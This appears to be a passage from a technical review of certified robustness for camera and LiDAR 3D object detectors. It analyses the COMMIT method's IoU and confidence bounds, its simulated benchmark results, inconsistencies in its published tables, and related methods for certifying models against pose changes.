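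### Which true box the prediction must match

When the car turns or moves away, its true box changes. But Theorem 4 compares the prediction with one fixed true box, and the pseudocode passes that box as a single variable, which it never updates from one interval to the next.

The published results rule out a literal reading, in which the true box stays fixed while the car moves. A car 4 m long that has moved 5 m no longer overlaps its old box, so an accurate detector would have an IoU of zero at the far end of the distance range. Huang and colleagues report certificates at an IoU of 0.5 for the whole range from 10 to 15 m, so their program must have updated the true box.

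Even if the program does this for every interval, a small gap remains because the true box also moves within an interval. The Jaccard distance, defined as 1 − IoU, can close this gap. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two boxes is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If the true box moves slightly, its IoU with any predicted box therefore drops by at most the Jaccard distance between the old and new true boxes. This distance is 0.005 for a 4 m long car that moves 1 cm, and about 0.002 for a turn of 0.1°. Subtracting these amounts from the bound makes it valid throughout the interval, and only scenes very close to the threshold would lose their certificates.

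### Fourteen limits and one failure probability

An IoU certificate requires all 14 limits to hold at once in each interval, but the pseudocode divides α only by the number of intervals. Each limit may then fail with a probability of 0.05/600, and a rotation scene has 14 × 600 = 8,400 limits. These failure probabilities add up to 0.7, so the argument guarantees only 30% confidence instead of the stated 95%.

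The real chance of error is probably much smaller, since the limits come from the same noisy copies and tend to fail together, but the proof can't rely on this.

Also dividing α by 14 restores the 95% and weakens the certificate only slightly. At ε = 0.5, the safe lower limit moves from the 254th lowest value to the 246th, and the upper limit also moves outwards by eight places. The largest usable ε falls from about 2.35 to 2.26. A certificate that covers the confidence score as well as the box has 15 limits per interval, so α must be divided by 15 instead.

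Chiang and colleagues did not need such a division because they set a much stricter confidence level from the start, 99.999% for each limit. A 2D box has four coordinates and a label, each with two limits, so the chance that any of the ten limits fails is at most 0.01%.

### Exact bounds for flat boxes

The lowest possible IoU is easy to compute exactly for boxes drawn upright on an image. The positions of the left, right, top and bottom edges define such a box. Given an interval for each position, Chiang and colleagues compute the IoU for all 16 combinations of lower and upper limits and take the smallest. But if the intervals for the left and right edges, or for the top and bottom edges, meet or overlap, the bound is zero because the box could shrink to nothing.

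In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) prove that checking the combinations is enough. If three edges stay fixed, the IoU rises as the fourth edge approaches its true position and falls as it moves away. The worst position for each edge is therefore at one end of its interval. The group, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed the method for detectors that find a runway as an aircraft comes in to land. The 2025 conference version is titled *VerifIoU*.

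They compare this exact bound with ordinary interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the IoU formula with an interval and calculates with those intervals. This method does not account for the same edge affecting both the intersection and the union. Suppose a 4 by 1.8 m rectangle has edges uncertain by 0.2 m at the front and back and by 0.1 m at the sides. Interval arithmetic combines the intersection of the smallest possible rectangle with the area of the largest and gives a bound of 0.56, while the exact worst case is 0.80.

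The effect on certificates was large. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested a small network with three convolutional layers on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavik's domestic airport, each 256 by 256 pixels. A deterministic verifier, CROWN, computed the intervals for the edges. The table shows the share of boxes whose IoU provably stayed at 0.5 or more when every pixel value could change by up to a given amount.

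| Largest change per pixel value | Interval arithmetic | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |

Both columns use the same network and the same intervals, so the difference comes only from the last step. The exact bound took longer to compute than interval arithmetic, but the time was negligible compared with the analysis of the network.

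However, the changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0006 is about 0.15 of a grey level. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also assume that the true box stays where it is, which holds for changes in noise, brightness and contrast but not for a change of pose. Lébé and colleagues describe more recent work by Nirala and Sarkar (2025), who trained and certified a YOLOv2-based runway detector on images of 128 by 128 pixels, again against small changes in pixel values. Lébé and colleagues judge that such formal methods don't yet apply to large detectors and datasets.

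### Tighter bounds for boxes that turn

The 16-combination rule doesn't directly apply to a box with a yaw, because a turned box isn't aligned with the coordinate axes and its IoU need not fall steadily as the yaw moves away from the true value. Most of the slack in COMMIT's bound can still be removed without running the detector again.

For a fixed yaw and size, the overlap is lowest when the centre is at one of the four corners of the rectangle of possible centres. This follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which implies that the square root of the overlap area of two convex shapes is a concave function of their displacement, as long as they overlap. A concave function on a rectangle takes its lowest value at a corner. It is therefore enough to test the four corners at every 0.1° of the yaw interval and subtract the small Jaccard distance for the angles in between. For the worked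 example, this gives a bound of 0.81 instead of 0.64. For a known centre and a yaw uncertain by ±5°, it gives about 0.89 instead of 0.62.

The smoothing method in *Center Smoothing* (2021) avoids separate intervals by treating the whole output as one object. It certifies an upper bound on the Jaccard distance (1 − IoU) between the boxes predicted before and after a change in the image. If that distance is at most 0.2, the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.8. The first prediction may be wrong, but the triangle inequality can still bound the second box's overlap with the true box. If the first box has an IoU of 0.9 with the true box, the second has at least 0.7, provided that the true box has not moved.

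Verifying outputs together has also helped with keypoint detectors, which locate particular points on an object. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies the errors of all points jointly, whereas an earlier method checked each point separately. With the same permitted errors, the joint method verified more images, and the share it verified was closer to the success rate in ordinary tests. It was still better when the changed part of the image overlapped the object, although both methods then verified fewer cases.

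## Certified results for five detectors in simulation

Huang and colleagues applied both bounds to five detectors in 124 simulated scenes, half with a turning car and half with a car at varying distances. Over the widest ranges, two of the three fusion detectors did better than either single-sensor detector, each on a different measure.

### The simulated scenes

No benchmark for certified fusion detectors existed, so Huang and colleagues built one in the CARLA simulator, based on the design of *KITTI-CARLA* (Deschaud, 2021). Deschaud had recreated the sensors of the KITTI recording car, with a 64-beam LiDAR in the middle of the roof and two colour cameras, and had recorded 5,000 frames in each of seven virtual maps. Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 frames in one map, Town01, with 100 vehicles and 50 pedestrians in random places, and used 3,500 for training and 1,500 for testing. The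 certification scenes are also in Town01, so the detectors were not tested in an unfamiliar town.

There are 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for distance, at 15 locations. In each set, a blue car appears at all 15 locations, with and without buildings but never with pedestrians, which makes 30 scenes. Red and black cars appear at only four of the locations, in every combination of buildings and pedestrians, which makes another 32. Those four locations account for 40 of the 62 scenes in each set.

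Each of the 62 scenes accounts for 1.61 percentage points of a rate. Scenes at the same location resemble one another, so the 62 scenes provide less information than 62 independent ones would. Even with independent scenes, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### The five detectors

MonoCon estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image. SECOND uses only LiDAR, and it divides the point cloud into small cells and skips the empty ones. The other three are fusion detectors, which use both camera and LiDAR data. CLOCs runs SECOND alongside an image detector, Faster R-CNN, and combines their candidate boxes. FocalsConv and MVX-Net combine the data earlier, by adding image features to the LiDAR data inside the network.

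On real KITTI recordings, Huang and colleagues report average precision for cars of moderate difficulty of 19.03% for MonoCon, 78.43% for SECOND, 80.67% for CLOCs, 85.22% for FocalsConv and 85.9% for MVX-Net. All five score 100% on the simulated test frames. The simulation is evidently much easier than a real street, especially for the camera-only detector, MonoCon, whose certified rates probably overstate real-world robustness the most.

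The car's colour probably doesn't affect the simulated laser scan. If so, and if the pedestrians stand in the same places each time, SECOND received only 38 different scenes per type of pose change instead of 62.

### Attacked and certified rates

Each cell in the tables below gives a smoothed detector's attacked rate and then its certified rate, in per cent. The attacked rate is the share of scenes in which a search for failures found none. For distance, the search moved the car in steps of 1 mm. Asterisks mark doubtful figures.

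Confidence of at least 0.8:

| Detector | Sensors | ±10° | ±30° | 10–11 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 80.65 / 75.81 | 80.65 / 75.81 | 66.13 / 64.52 | 27.42 / 27.42 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 88.71 / 88.71 | 50.00 / 50.00 | 93.55 / 67.74 | 83.87 / 61.29 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96.77 / 54.84 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | both | 100 / 100 | 93.55 / 99.71* | 100 / 100 | 95.16 / 85.48 |

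IoU of at least 0.5:

| Detector | Sensors | ±10° | ±30° | 10–11 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 82.26 / 0 | 3.23 / 0 | 77.42 / 41.94 | 1.61 / 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 100 / 100* | 54.84 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 80.65* / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 100 / 100 | 98.39 / 53.23 | 100 / 79.03 | 80.65 / 48.39 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 8.06 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

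In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report that for turns of up to 30° they can certify confident detection in all scenes and an IoU of 0.5 in 53.23% of them. These figures come from different detectors. For FocalsConv, COMMIT certifies confident detection in every scene but the IoU in none. For CLOCs, it certifies the IoU in 53.23% of scenes but confident detection in only 50%.

A car runs one detector, so the more useful figure is the share of scenes in which the same detector has both a confidence certificate and an IoU certificate. Huang and colleagues do not report this share, but the separate rates for the two certificates put bounds on it. For turns of up to 30°, CLOCs has a confidence certificate in 31 of the 62 scenes and an IoU certificate in 33, so it has both in at least 2 scenes (3%) and at most 31 (50%). For distances from 10 to 15 m, the share is between 10% and 48%.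 The other four detectors have no IoU certificates over either range, so they never have both. For turns of up to 10°, CLOCs has an IoU certificate in every scene, so it has both certificates in 88.71% of scenes.

### How close the certificates come to the search

Huang and colleagues describe their certificates as tight in many cases. The certificates are tight for confidence under rotation, where the attacked and certified rates are equal for CLOCs and FocalsConv and differ by only three scenes for MonoCon.

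The gap is wider for distance. Between 10 and 12 m, the search found a failure of FocalsConv in only two scenes, but COMMIT certified it in only three. For CLOCs between 10 and 15 m, the search found no failure in 52 scenes, and COMMIT certified 38. For MonoCon, the number of scenes with no failure found and the number certified never differ by more than three. This could be because changing the distance distorts the point cloud so much. MVX-Net also uses LiDAR, but COMMIT certified it in 61 scenes between 10 and 12 m, so its confidence probably stays above 0.8 on nearly all noisy copies.

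For IoU, MVX-Net has the largest possible gap, 100% against 0%, for both distance and rotation. The loose hull bound must account for part of this gap. But CLOCs is subject to the same bound and still gets certificates, so MVX-Net's boxes probably also vary more between noisy copies.

Smoothing can raise or lower a detector's success rate under attack. For turns of up to 30°, the search found no confidence failure in 3.23% of scenes for the original MVX-Net and 93.55% for the smoothed version. For turns of up to 20°, the original CLOCs passed in every scene and the smoothed version in half of them, so getting a certificate for CLOCs over that range means giving up a lot of tested performance.

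### Does fusion make detectors more robust?

Huang and colleagues conclude that current fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor ones, and the best results for each type support this. For turns of up to 30°, the best certified rate for confidence is 100% with fusion and 75.81% without. For distances from 10 to 15 m, it is 85.48% with fusion and 27.42% without. At an IoU of 0.5, CLOCs, a fusion detector, has certificates over both ranges, while the single-sensor detectors have none.

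However, this compares the best of three fusion detectors with the best of two others, and the best fusion detector varies from column to column. Individual fusion detectors often do worse than a single-sensor detector. MonoCon's certified confidence rate for turns of up to 30° is 26 points higher than that of CLOCs. Between 10 and 11 m, MonoCon beats FocalsConv on confidence and beats FocalsConv and MVX-Net on IoU. CLOCs is the only fusion detector with any certificate at an IoU of 0.5, so the evidence for fusion on that measure comes from one design.

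CLOCs contains SECOND, so comparing the two is the closest thing here to a controlled test of adding a camera. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the camera raises the certified rate for turns of up to 30° from 0 to 50%. But at a threshold of 0.5, according to the detailed tables in the 2024 preprint by Huang and colleagues, SECOND alone is certified in all scenes for turns of up to 25°, and CLOCs in only 67.74%. For distance at the same threshold, CLOCs is certified in every scene over the whole range and SECOND in none. The camera therefore clearly improves certification for distance but can reduce it for rotation.

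Training also affects whether a second source of data helps. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests a camera-based detector that also receives the positions of objects over a radio link (V2X, or vehicle-to-everything communication), and adds random rotation and displacement to those positions. When this noise is high, a model trained without it falls to 0.02 on the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. Models trained with noise stay close to or above the camera-only baseline in most settings, apparently because they learn to give unreliable positions less weight. All the smoothed detectors in COMMIT were trained with noise, so their results provide little evidence about how fusion detectors with ordinary training would compare.

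### Confidence thresholds and noise levels

The ranking depends heavily on the confidence threshold, set at 0.8, and on the noise level. The table shows the preprint's certified rates, in per cent, for turns of up to 30°. The preprint does not include MVX-Net.

| Detector | σ = 0.25: above 0.2 | above 0.5 | above 0.8 | σ = 0.5: above 0.2 | above 0.5 | above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 91.94 | 91.94 | 75.81 | 70.97 | 70.97 | 30.65 |
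| SECOND | 100 | 62.90 | 0 | 100 | 20.97 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 98.39 | 67.74 | 50.00 | 100 | 93.55 | 79.03 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SECOND appears useless at a score threshold of 0.8 and perfect at 0.2, because it detects the car in every scene but gives it a low score. The same score can mean different things for different detectors, so using one threshold for all of them can make the comparison unfair. It would be fairer to set each detector's threshold so that they all produce the same number of false alarms.

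Doubling the noise reverses the order of MonoCon and CLOCs. At a threshold of 0.8, MonoCon has certificates in 16 more scenes than CLOCs when σ = 0.25, but in 30 fewer when σ = 0.5. The share of scenes with IoU certificates for CLOCs also rises with more noise, from 67.74% to 91.93% for turns of up to 25°. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger σ can reduce performance over small ranges but improve robustness over large ones, especially for stable detectors. This fits CLOCs, which loses one certified scene for turns of up to 10° and gains 18 for turns of up to 30°. MonoCon loses scenes over every range. It uses only the image, and noise with σ = 0.5 hides much of the image.

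The main results use σ = 0.25 for rotation, the setting that favours the camera-only detector over CLOCs. Using σ = 0.5 would have made the claim that fusion helps look stronger. The width of the pose intervals matters far less than σ, since making them up to three times narrower did not change the confidence rates.

In the preprint's rotation tests, the certified rates of all four detectors fall to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises CLOCs' certified rate from 53.23% to 98.39% for turns of up to 30°, but only from 48.39% to 51.61% for distances from 10 to 15 m. In about half of the distance scenes, the proof therefore fails completely rather than narrowly missing the threshold.

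### Explanations for the failures

Huang and colleagues looked at individual scenes in which detectors failed. In one, MonoCon, which uses only a camera, misses the car at some angle beyond 20°, while CLOCs detects it at every angle up to 30°. Huang and colleagues suggest that a puddle and distant trees of a similar colour interfere with MonoCon's detection. In another scene, the car is far away and takes up too few pixels. SECOND fails in scenes with benches or grass close to the car, where the car's laser points may be hard to separate from those of its surroundings.

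These explanations are plausible but untested. The benchmark varies the car's colour, the buildings and the pedestrians to study their effects, but the preprint's tables give separate rates for only one setting, the blue car with buildings and no pedestrians. In that setting, CLOCs has confidence certificates for turns of up to 30° in 11 of 15 scenes. Subtracting these from the total shows that it has them in 20 of the other 47 scenes (43%). The surroundings or the colour may therefore matter a good deal, although the two groups of scenes also differ in their mix of locations.

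FocalsConv's failure at greater distances is the most striking. Between 10 and 12 m, the search found smoothed confidence below 0.8 in only two of the 62 scenes. When the range was extended to 15 m, it found confidence below 0.2 in 57 scenes, so the detector effectively stopped detecting the car in them. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv depends heavily on image features and that a change of distance disturbs both inputs at once.

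That explanation is incomplete. MonoCon uses only the image, yet its confidence stayed above 0.5 in half of the scenes over the same range. MVX-Net also combines the sensors inside the network and did far better. FocalsConv also had a perfect score on the simulated test frames, which presumably contain many cars more than 12 m away. Running FocalsConv with one input held fixed at a time, for instance with the image from 11 m and the point cloud from 14 m, would show which sensor causes the collapse.

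### Checking the tables for errors

A reader can check tables like these without the code. With 62 scenes, every rate must be a whole number divided by 62. A certified rate should not exceed the rate measured under attack. No rate can rise when the range widens or the threshold goes up. Results for a subset of scenes must be consistent with the results for all 62.

MVX-Net's certified confidence rate of 99.71% for turns of up to 30° does not correspond to a whole number of scenes, since 61 scenes would give 98.39% and 62 would give 100%. It also exceeds the attacked rate of 93.55%, the only one of the 100 pairs of rates in the AAAI paper where this happens. A small excess is possible in principle because the search estimates each median from a finite sample. The intended figure may be 88.71%, or 55 scenes, which would pass both checks. MVX-Net would then still have a much higher rate than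 MonoCon and CLOCs.

The figures for SECOND contain a more serious contradiction. In the main table, SECOND is certified at an IoU of 0.5 in all 62 scenes for turns of up to 20°. But the preprint's comparison of interval widths, which uses 15 of those scenes, reports no certificates for SECOND, even at an IoU of 0.3. If the comparison is right, SECOND can be certified in at most 47 of the 62 scenes, or 75.81%. The comparison may have used the wrong noise level for IoU, since SECOND has no IoU certificates at σ = 0.5.

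This contradiction matters for the fusion claim. If the 100% figure is right, a LiDAR-only detector beats every fusion detector on certified IoU for rotations of up to 15° and 20°, where CLOCs reaches 87.10% and 69.35%. If the zeros reflect the real performance, CLOCs leads in every rotation range.

Other figures for SECOND also differ between tables. For turns of up to 10°, the original detector keeps its confidence above 0.8 in 19.35% of scenes in the main table and 0% in the preprint's detailed table. For distances from 10 to 15 m, the smoothed detector's attacked IoU rate is 80.65% in one table and 100% in the other. The lower figure matches the one for CLOCs, so it may be a copying error. Neither difference changes a certified rate.

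Some results for CLOCs at σ = 0.5 also look copied. Its certified rate at an IoU of 0.3 rises from 95.16% for turns of up to 25° to 98.39% for turns of up to 30°, which is impossible because the wider range includes the narrower one. The smoothed and certified IoU figures for 30° are identical to those from the tests at σ = 0.25. The correct certified rate for 30° at an IoU of 0.5 is therefore unknown, though it can't exceed the 91.93% for 25°.

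For MonoCon, all ten attacked rates in the main distance table are the same before and after smoothing. The original and smoothed detectors are very unlikely to fail in the same number of scenes in every case, since the smoothed one runs on very noisy images. If one column is a copy of the other, the small gap between MonoCon's attacked and certified rates for distance can't be used to judge how tight the certificates are.

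The text of the AAAI paper has its own errors. Huang and colleagues give the gain in certified confidence over single-sensor detectors as 25.19%, but the difference between 100% and 75.81% is 24.19 percentage points. They also rank CLOCs first for distance on both confidence and IoU, although MVX-Net has a higher certified confidence rate than CLOCs in every distance range, for example 85.48% against 61.29% from 10 to 15 m.

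Huang (2023) reported that certification was "at least 48.39% higher" for fusion detectors than for single-sensor ones in *Certified robustness of modern machine learning methods*, a master's thesis that includes an early version of COMMIT. In the published abstract, where this is the main figure, Huang and colleagues changed "at least" to "at most". The figure matches CLOCs' lead in certified IoU from 10 to 15 m, but it is neither a minimum nor a maximum. CLOCs leads by only 24.19 points in confidence for turns of up to 30°, and by 67.74 points in IoU for turns of up to 25°.

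CLOCs has the highest certified IoU over the two widest ranges, and FocalsConv's confidence is perfect under rotation but collapses with distance. The preprint and the AAAI paper agree on both results, and none of the errors above affects them. The general claim that fusion makes detectors more robust has much weaker support, because it depends on the threshold, the noise level, the choice of fusion detector and SECOND's disputed figures.

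### Code, corrections and replications

The preprint said the implementation would be released once a conference accepted the paper, and the AAAI version said the same for the benchmark. The AAAI page for the paper, dated 11 April 2025, links to neither code nor a correction. Huang's publication list, in *ZijianHuang CV*, offers only a PDF. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public code, correction or independent replication.

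Anyone repeating the tests could rebuild much of the benchmark, because the preprint lists all 15 location numbers in Town01 and the settings for each scene. But they would have to retrain the detectors with noise and guess how to pair the LiDAR points. Publishing the lowest certified confidence and IoU for each scene would take far less work, since five detectors, 124 scenes and five ranges per type of pose change give 6,200 numbers. Readers could then resolve the doubtful certified rates and count the scenes in which CLOCs has both certificates.

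## Other ways to obtain guarantees against changes of pose

COMMIT uses no formula for how a pose change alters the sensor data, so it needs hundreds of renderings per scene and an unproved assumption about the poses between those rendered. A proof that uses such a formula often needs less computation or fewer assumptions. The methods below use such formulas for simpler changes, such as a rotated photograph or a camera moving past a road sign.

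### Noise on the transformation's parameter

*TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2021) certifies image classifiers by adding noise to a transformation's parameter instead of to the pixels. For brightness, the smoothed classifier brightens or darkens the image many times, each time by a random amount, classifies each version and returns the most frequent class.

Write φ(x, α) for the image x after a transformation with parameter α. The method works most simply when two transformations in a row equal a single one whose parameter is their sum:

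φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β)

Brightness has this property, because adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Blur has it too, if the amount of blur is measured by its squared radius. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is always the same as applying it once with some other parameter, even if that parameter is not the sum of the first two.

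Suppose sunlight brightens an image x by α and the classifier then adds a random brightness G. The base classifier receives φ(x, α + G), which is the original image brightened by a random amount whose bell curve is shifted by α. The shift rule from ordinary smoothing therefore applies with d = |α|, however many pixels the image has. If the noise has σ = 0.3 and the winning class has a probability of 0.95, the prediction stays the same for every brightness change up to 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 0.49, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

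This is far more than pixel noise can cover. A brightness change of 0.4 in an ImageNet picture has a Euclidean length of about 155, while Cohen's certificates with pixel noise covered a length of 0.5. Li and colleagues certified the correct class for 70.0% of their ImageNet test images under brightness changes of up to 40%. An undefended network classified 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 18.4% when they attacked it with the same range of changes.

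Exponential noise gives a better guarantee than Gaussian noise against blur, because an attacker can add blur but not remove it, so the shift goes in only one direction. At a winning probability of 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies a shift of Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.3 standard deviations, while exponential noise certifies ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9.

Both the proof and the deployed classifier need the formula. The proof uses it to rewrite a changed image with added noise as the original image with shifted noise. The deployed classifier receives only the changed image and must apply further random transformations to it. Software can brighten any photograph, but it has no formula for rotating a photographed car by another 7°. COMMIT avoids this problem by adding noise to pixel values and point coordinates, which software can always do.

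### Rotating a photograph

Rotating a flat image about its centre almost has the additive property, but rotating it twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and the software has to interpolate their colours. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues therefore return to pixel noise. They rotate the image to N angles, certify a Euclidean radius around each rotated image, and show that the image at every other angle lies within the certified radius of one of them.

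COMMIT's interval method follows the same plan, but it assumes how far the image can move between two renderings, while Li and colleagues prove it. Let g(α) be the squared distance between the image at angle α and the image at one of the N angles. They calculate g at a series of closely spaced angles γ₁, γ₂ and so on. For every α between two neighbours,

g(α) ≤ ½[g(γⱼ) + g(γⱼ₊₁)] + L(γⱼ₊₁ − γⱼ)

Here L is a limit on how fast g can change, derived from the formula for rotation. A pixel at distance r from the centre takes its colour from a point that moves along a circle of radius r. Per unit of angle, its colour therefore changes by at most r times the largest difference between adjacent pixels on that path. Adding these limits over all pixels gives L.

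The closely spaced angles take little computation because they require only rotating the image, not running the classifier. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, one setting used 556 angles for the classifier and 200 grid points in each gap between them. The distance calculation took less than two seconds per image on average. The same two-level scheme would suit COMMIT's renderings, but a simulator does not provide a value for L. When the edge of a car crosses a pixel, the pixel's colour can jump from paint to sky. Li and colleagues remove the comparable jumps at the corners of a rotated photograph by blackening everything outside the largest centred circle.

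For rotations of up to 30° either way, they certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10.6% for DeepG, an earlier deterministic method. On ImageNet they certified 30.4%. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% lowered this only to 26.8%, so a second parameter can reduce the certified rate only slightly when it has a simple formula. Across their ImageNet tests, certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image.

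Smoothing hardly improved the measured robustness to rotation on ImageNet, though. Under attack, the smoothed classifier was right on 37.8% of images and the undefended one on 37.0%. The smoothed classifier does add a proof of robustness. The rotation also differs from that of a turning car, because the whole picture tips sideways and nothing new comes into view.

### Point clouds and camera motion

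Rigidly rotating a point cloud requires no interpolation, and the angles of two rotations about the same axis add exactly, so adding noise to the angle gives a guarantee directly. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) extended the approach to point clouds, and *3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) presented a related method. Both certify classifiers, which label a single object from its points. In these tests, a rotated object keeps all its points, unlike a turning car in a LiDAR scan.

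Another advantage of adding noise to the angle rather than the coordinates is that it takes only one random number, however many points there are. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, argue that ordinary smoothing can't reliably certify point-cloud models because it requires a fixed input size and because small shifts can change which points are neighbours or how the software preprocesses them. Ordinary smoothing does require a fixed input size, and COMMIT has to meet that requirement somehow. The second objection is weaker, because the smoothing theorem holds for any function, including one that preprocesses its input and looks up neighbours.

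Camera motion is harder to express as a formula than rotation of a point cloud. When a camera moves forward, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones, so the new image depends on the distance of every visible surface. Hu and colleagues certified image models against camera motion by smoothing, first in 2022 and again in 2024 with noise on the pixels. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that these methods require a point cloud of the scene. A coloured point at (X, Y, Z) in front of the camera appears in the image at f × X/Z horizontally and f × Y/Z vertically from the centre, where f is the focal length, so the new image can be calculated from the point cloud. A car with LiDAR can record such a cloud, but only of the surfaces visible from where it stands.

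### Pixel bounds for a moving camera

Durand and colleagues do without the point cloud by assuming that the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway. Any two photographs of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps positions in one image to positions in the other:

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and displacement, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface. The method then has four steps:

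1. For each pixel of the new image, use the formula to find where in the original image its colour comes from. As the camera pose varies, the pixel's brightness follows a curve.
2. Sample the curve and fit straight lines above and below it.
3. Use a limit on the curve's slope to calculate how far it could cross those lines between samples, and move the lines outwards by that amount.
4. Pass the lines for all pixels to VENUS, a deterministic verifier, which tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image between them.

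When a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the formula for a pixel's horizontal position simplifies to xc + f tan(θ + ψ), where xc is the centre of the image, f is the focal length and θ is the pixel's viewing angle before the turn. With a 90° field of view, a 5° turn moves the point at the centre of the image by 4.4% of the image's width.

Guarantees against pure camera rotation do not require a flat scene, because every line of sight still ends at the same surface. A certificate against a slightly twisted camera mount could therefore cover a whole street. Guarantees against camera displacement require a flat scene and an unobstructed view.

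Durand and colleagues tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table shows the share of images for which they proved that camera rotations from 0 to 5° do not change the network's correct answer.

| Camera rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
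| Roll (tipping sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

For yaw on MNIST, the share of images with a guarantee falls from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. For a separate network that decides whether a runway is visible from a landing aircraft, the answer provably stayed the same on 16% of images for camera displacements of 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of 1°.

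Durand and colleagues are only partly justified in reading these rates as signs of systematic weakness, because showing a weakness requires an actual pose at which the network fails. The verifier may reject a network because of an image that no camera pose produces, since each pixel can vary between its two lines independently of the others. It also ran out of time in 180 cases, 178 of them on the traffic signs.

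Calculating the pixel bounds took an average of 1,859 seconds on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Even COMMIT's reduced camera images, at 64 by 87 pixels, have more than five times as many pixels. A detector that draws two-dimensional boxes would also need a final step like that of *VerifIoU* to turn the bounds into a guarantee about overlap.

### Certified poses for objects of known shape

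*Perception with Guarantees* starts from the image, works out which camera poses could have produced it, and returns a set of poses that must contain the true one. The method uses only geometry, so there is no neural network to verify. It needs an exact description of a target made of flat polygons, such as the number painted on a runway.

Before the flight, the method divides the possible poses into boxes. For each box, it calculates every pixel that the target could cover from any pose in it. When an image arrives, the method discards each box that could not have produced the lit pixels. It then uses the target's corners to narrow the remaining boxes. A corner must lie within a small group of pixels, and each such restriction gives a linear constraint on the pose.

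In a simulated landing with the runway number 30 as the target, the preparation took 1.9 hours. For each of 100 random poses, the first check left about 42 of 5,979 boxes. The final set covered 0.16% of the volume of all possible poses and took 2.8 seconds to calculate. In a second test, an event camera, which records changes in brightness, captured 138 images of a slow-vehicle sign from 0.5 to 1.5 m away. The final sets averaged 5.5% of the volume, or 1.2% after noise removal. They contained the true pose for every image.

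These percentages make the sets look smaller than they are, because a pose has six numbers. If the set shrank equally in all six directions, 0.16% of the volume would leave about a third of the range in each, since 0.34⁶ ≈ 0.0016. The guarantee also depends on the edges of the sign always being visible and on a noise limit of 1% of the pixels, which came from the recorded images themselves.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use a neural network to estimate the pose and bound its error. They first build a renderer from the camera's data and the corner coordinates of the target. This is the geometric generative model, and nothing in it is learned. They train the pose network on its images, run the network on a fine grid of poses and record the largest error e. The bound for all poses is

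error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + e

where η is the grid spacing, δ is the largest distance between two poses that give the same image, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the outputs of the renderer and the network can change. For the slow-vehicle sign, η = 50 mm, δ = 0, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.1651 and e = 375.4 mm, which gives a bound of 433.7 mm. The corresponding bound on the angles is 21.8°.

A position error of 434 mm is large for a sign 350 to 1,500 mm away. The network's median error is 57 mm, so the bound mostly reflects the worst of 1.58 million grid poses. Classical geometric solvers had median errors of about 4 to 10 mm on the poses they solved, but one rarely worked and the others solved only 70% to 86% of poses. Their angle errors reached 66° or more, compared with 11.5° for the network.

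The proof has a gap because no finite L₁ exists. The renderer produces black-and-white images, so as the camera moves, the image stays the same until at least one pixel switches between black and white. That change has a length of at least 1, however small the movement that causes it.

One can repair the position bound by leaving out L₁ and using the distance between the images directly:

error ≤ e + η + L₂ × (largest distance from any image to that of the nearest grid pose)

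Even if all 307,200 pixels of a 640 by 480 image changed, this distance would be at most 554, and the bound would be 375 + 50 + 92 = 517 mm. The position guarantee therefore still holds in a slightly weaker form, provided that L₂ is correct. For the angles, the same calculation gives 113°, which is too large to be useful, so a useful bound would require a much tighter limit on the distance between the images.

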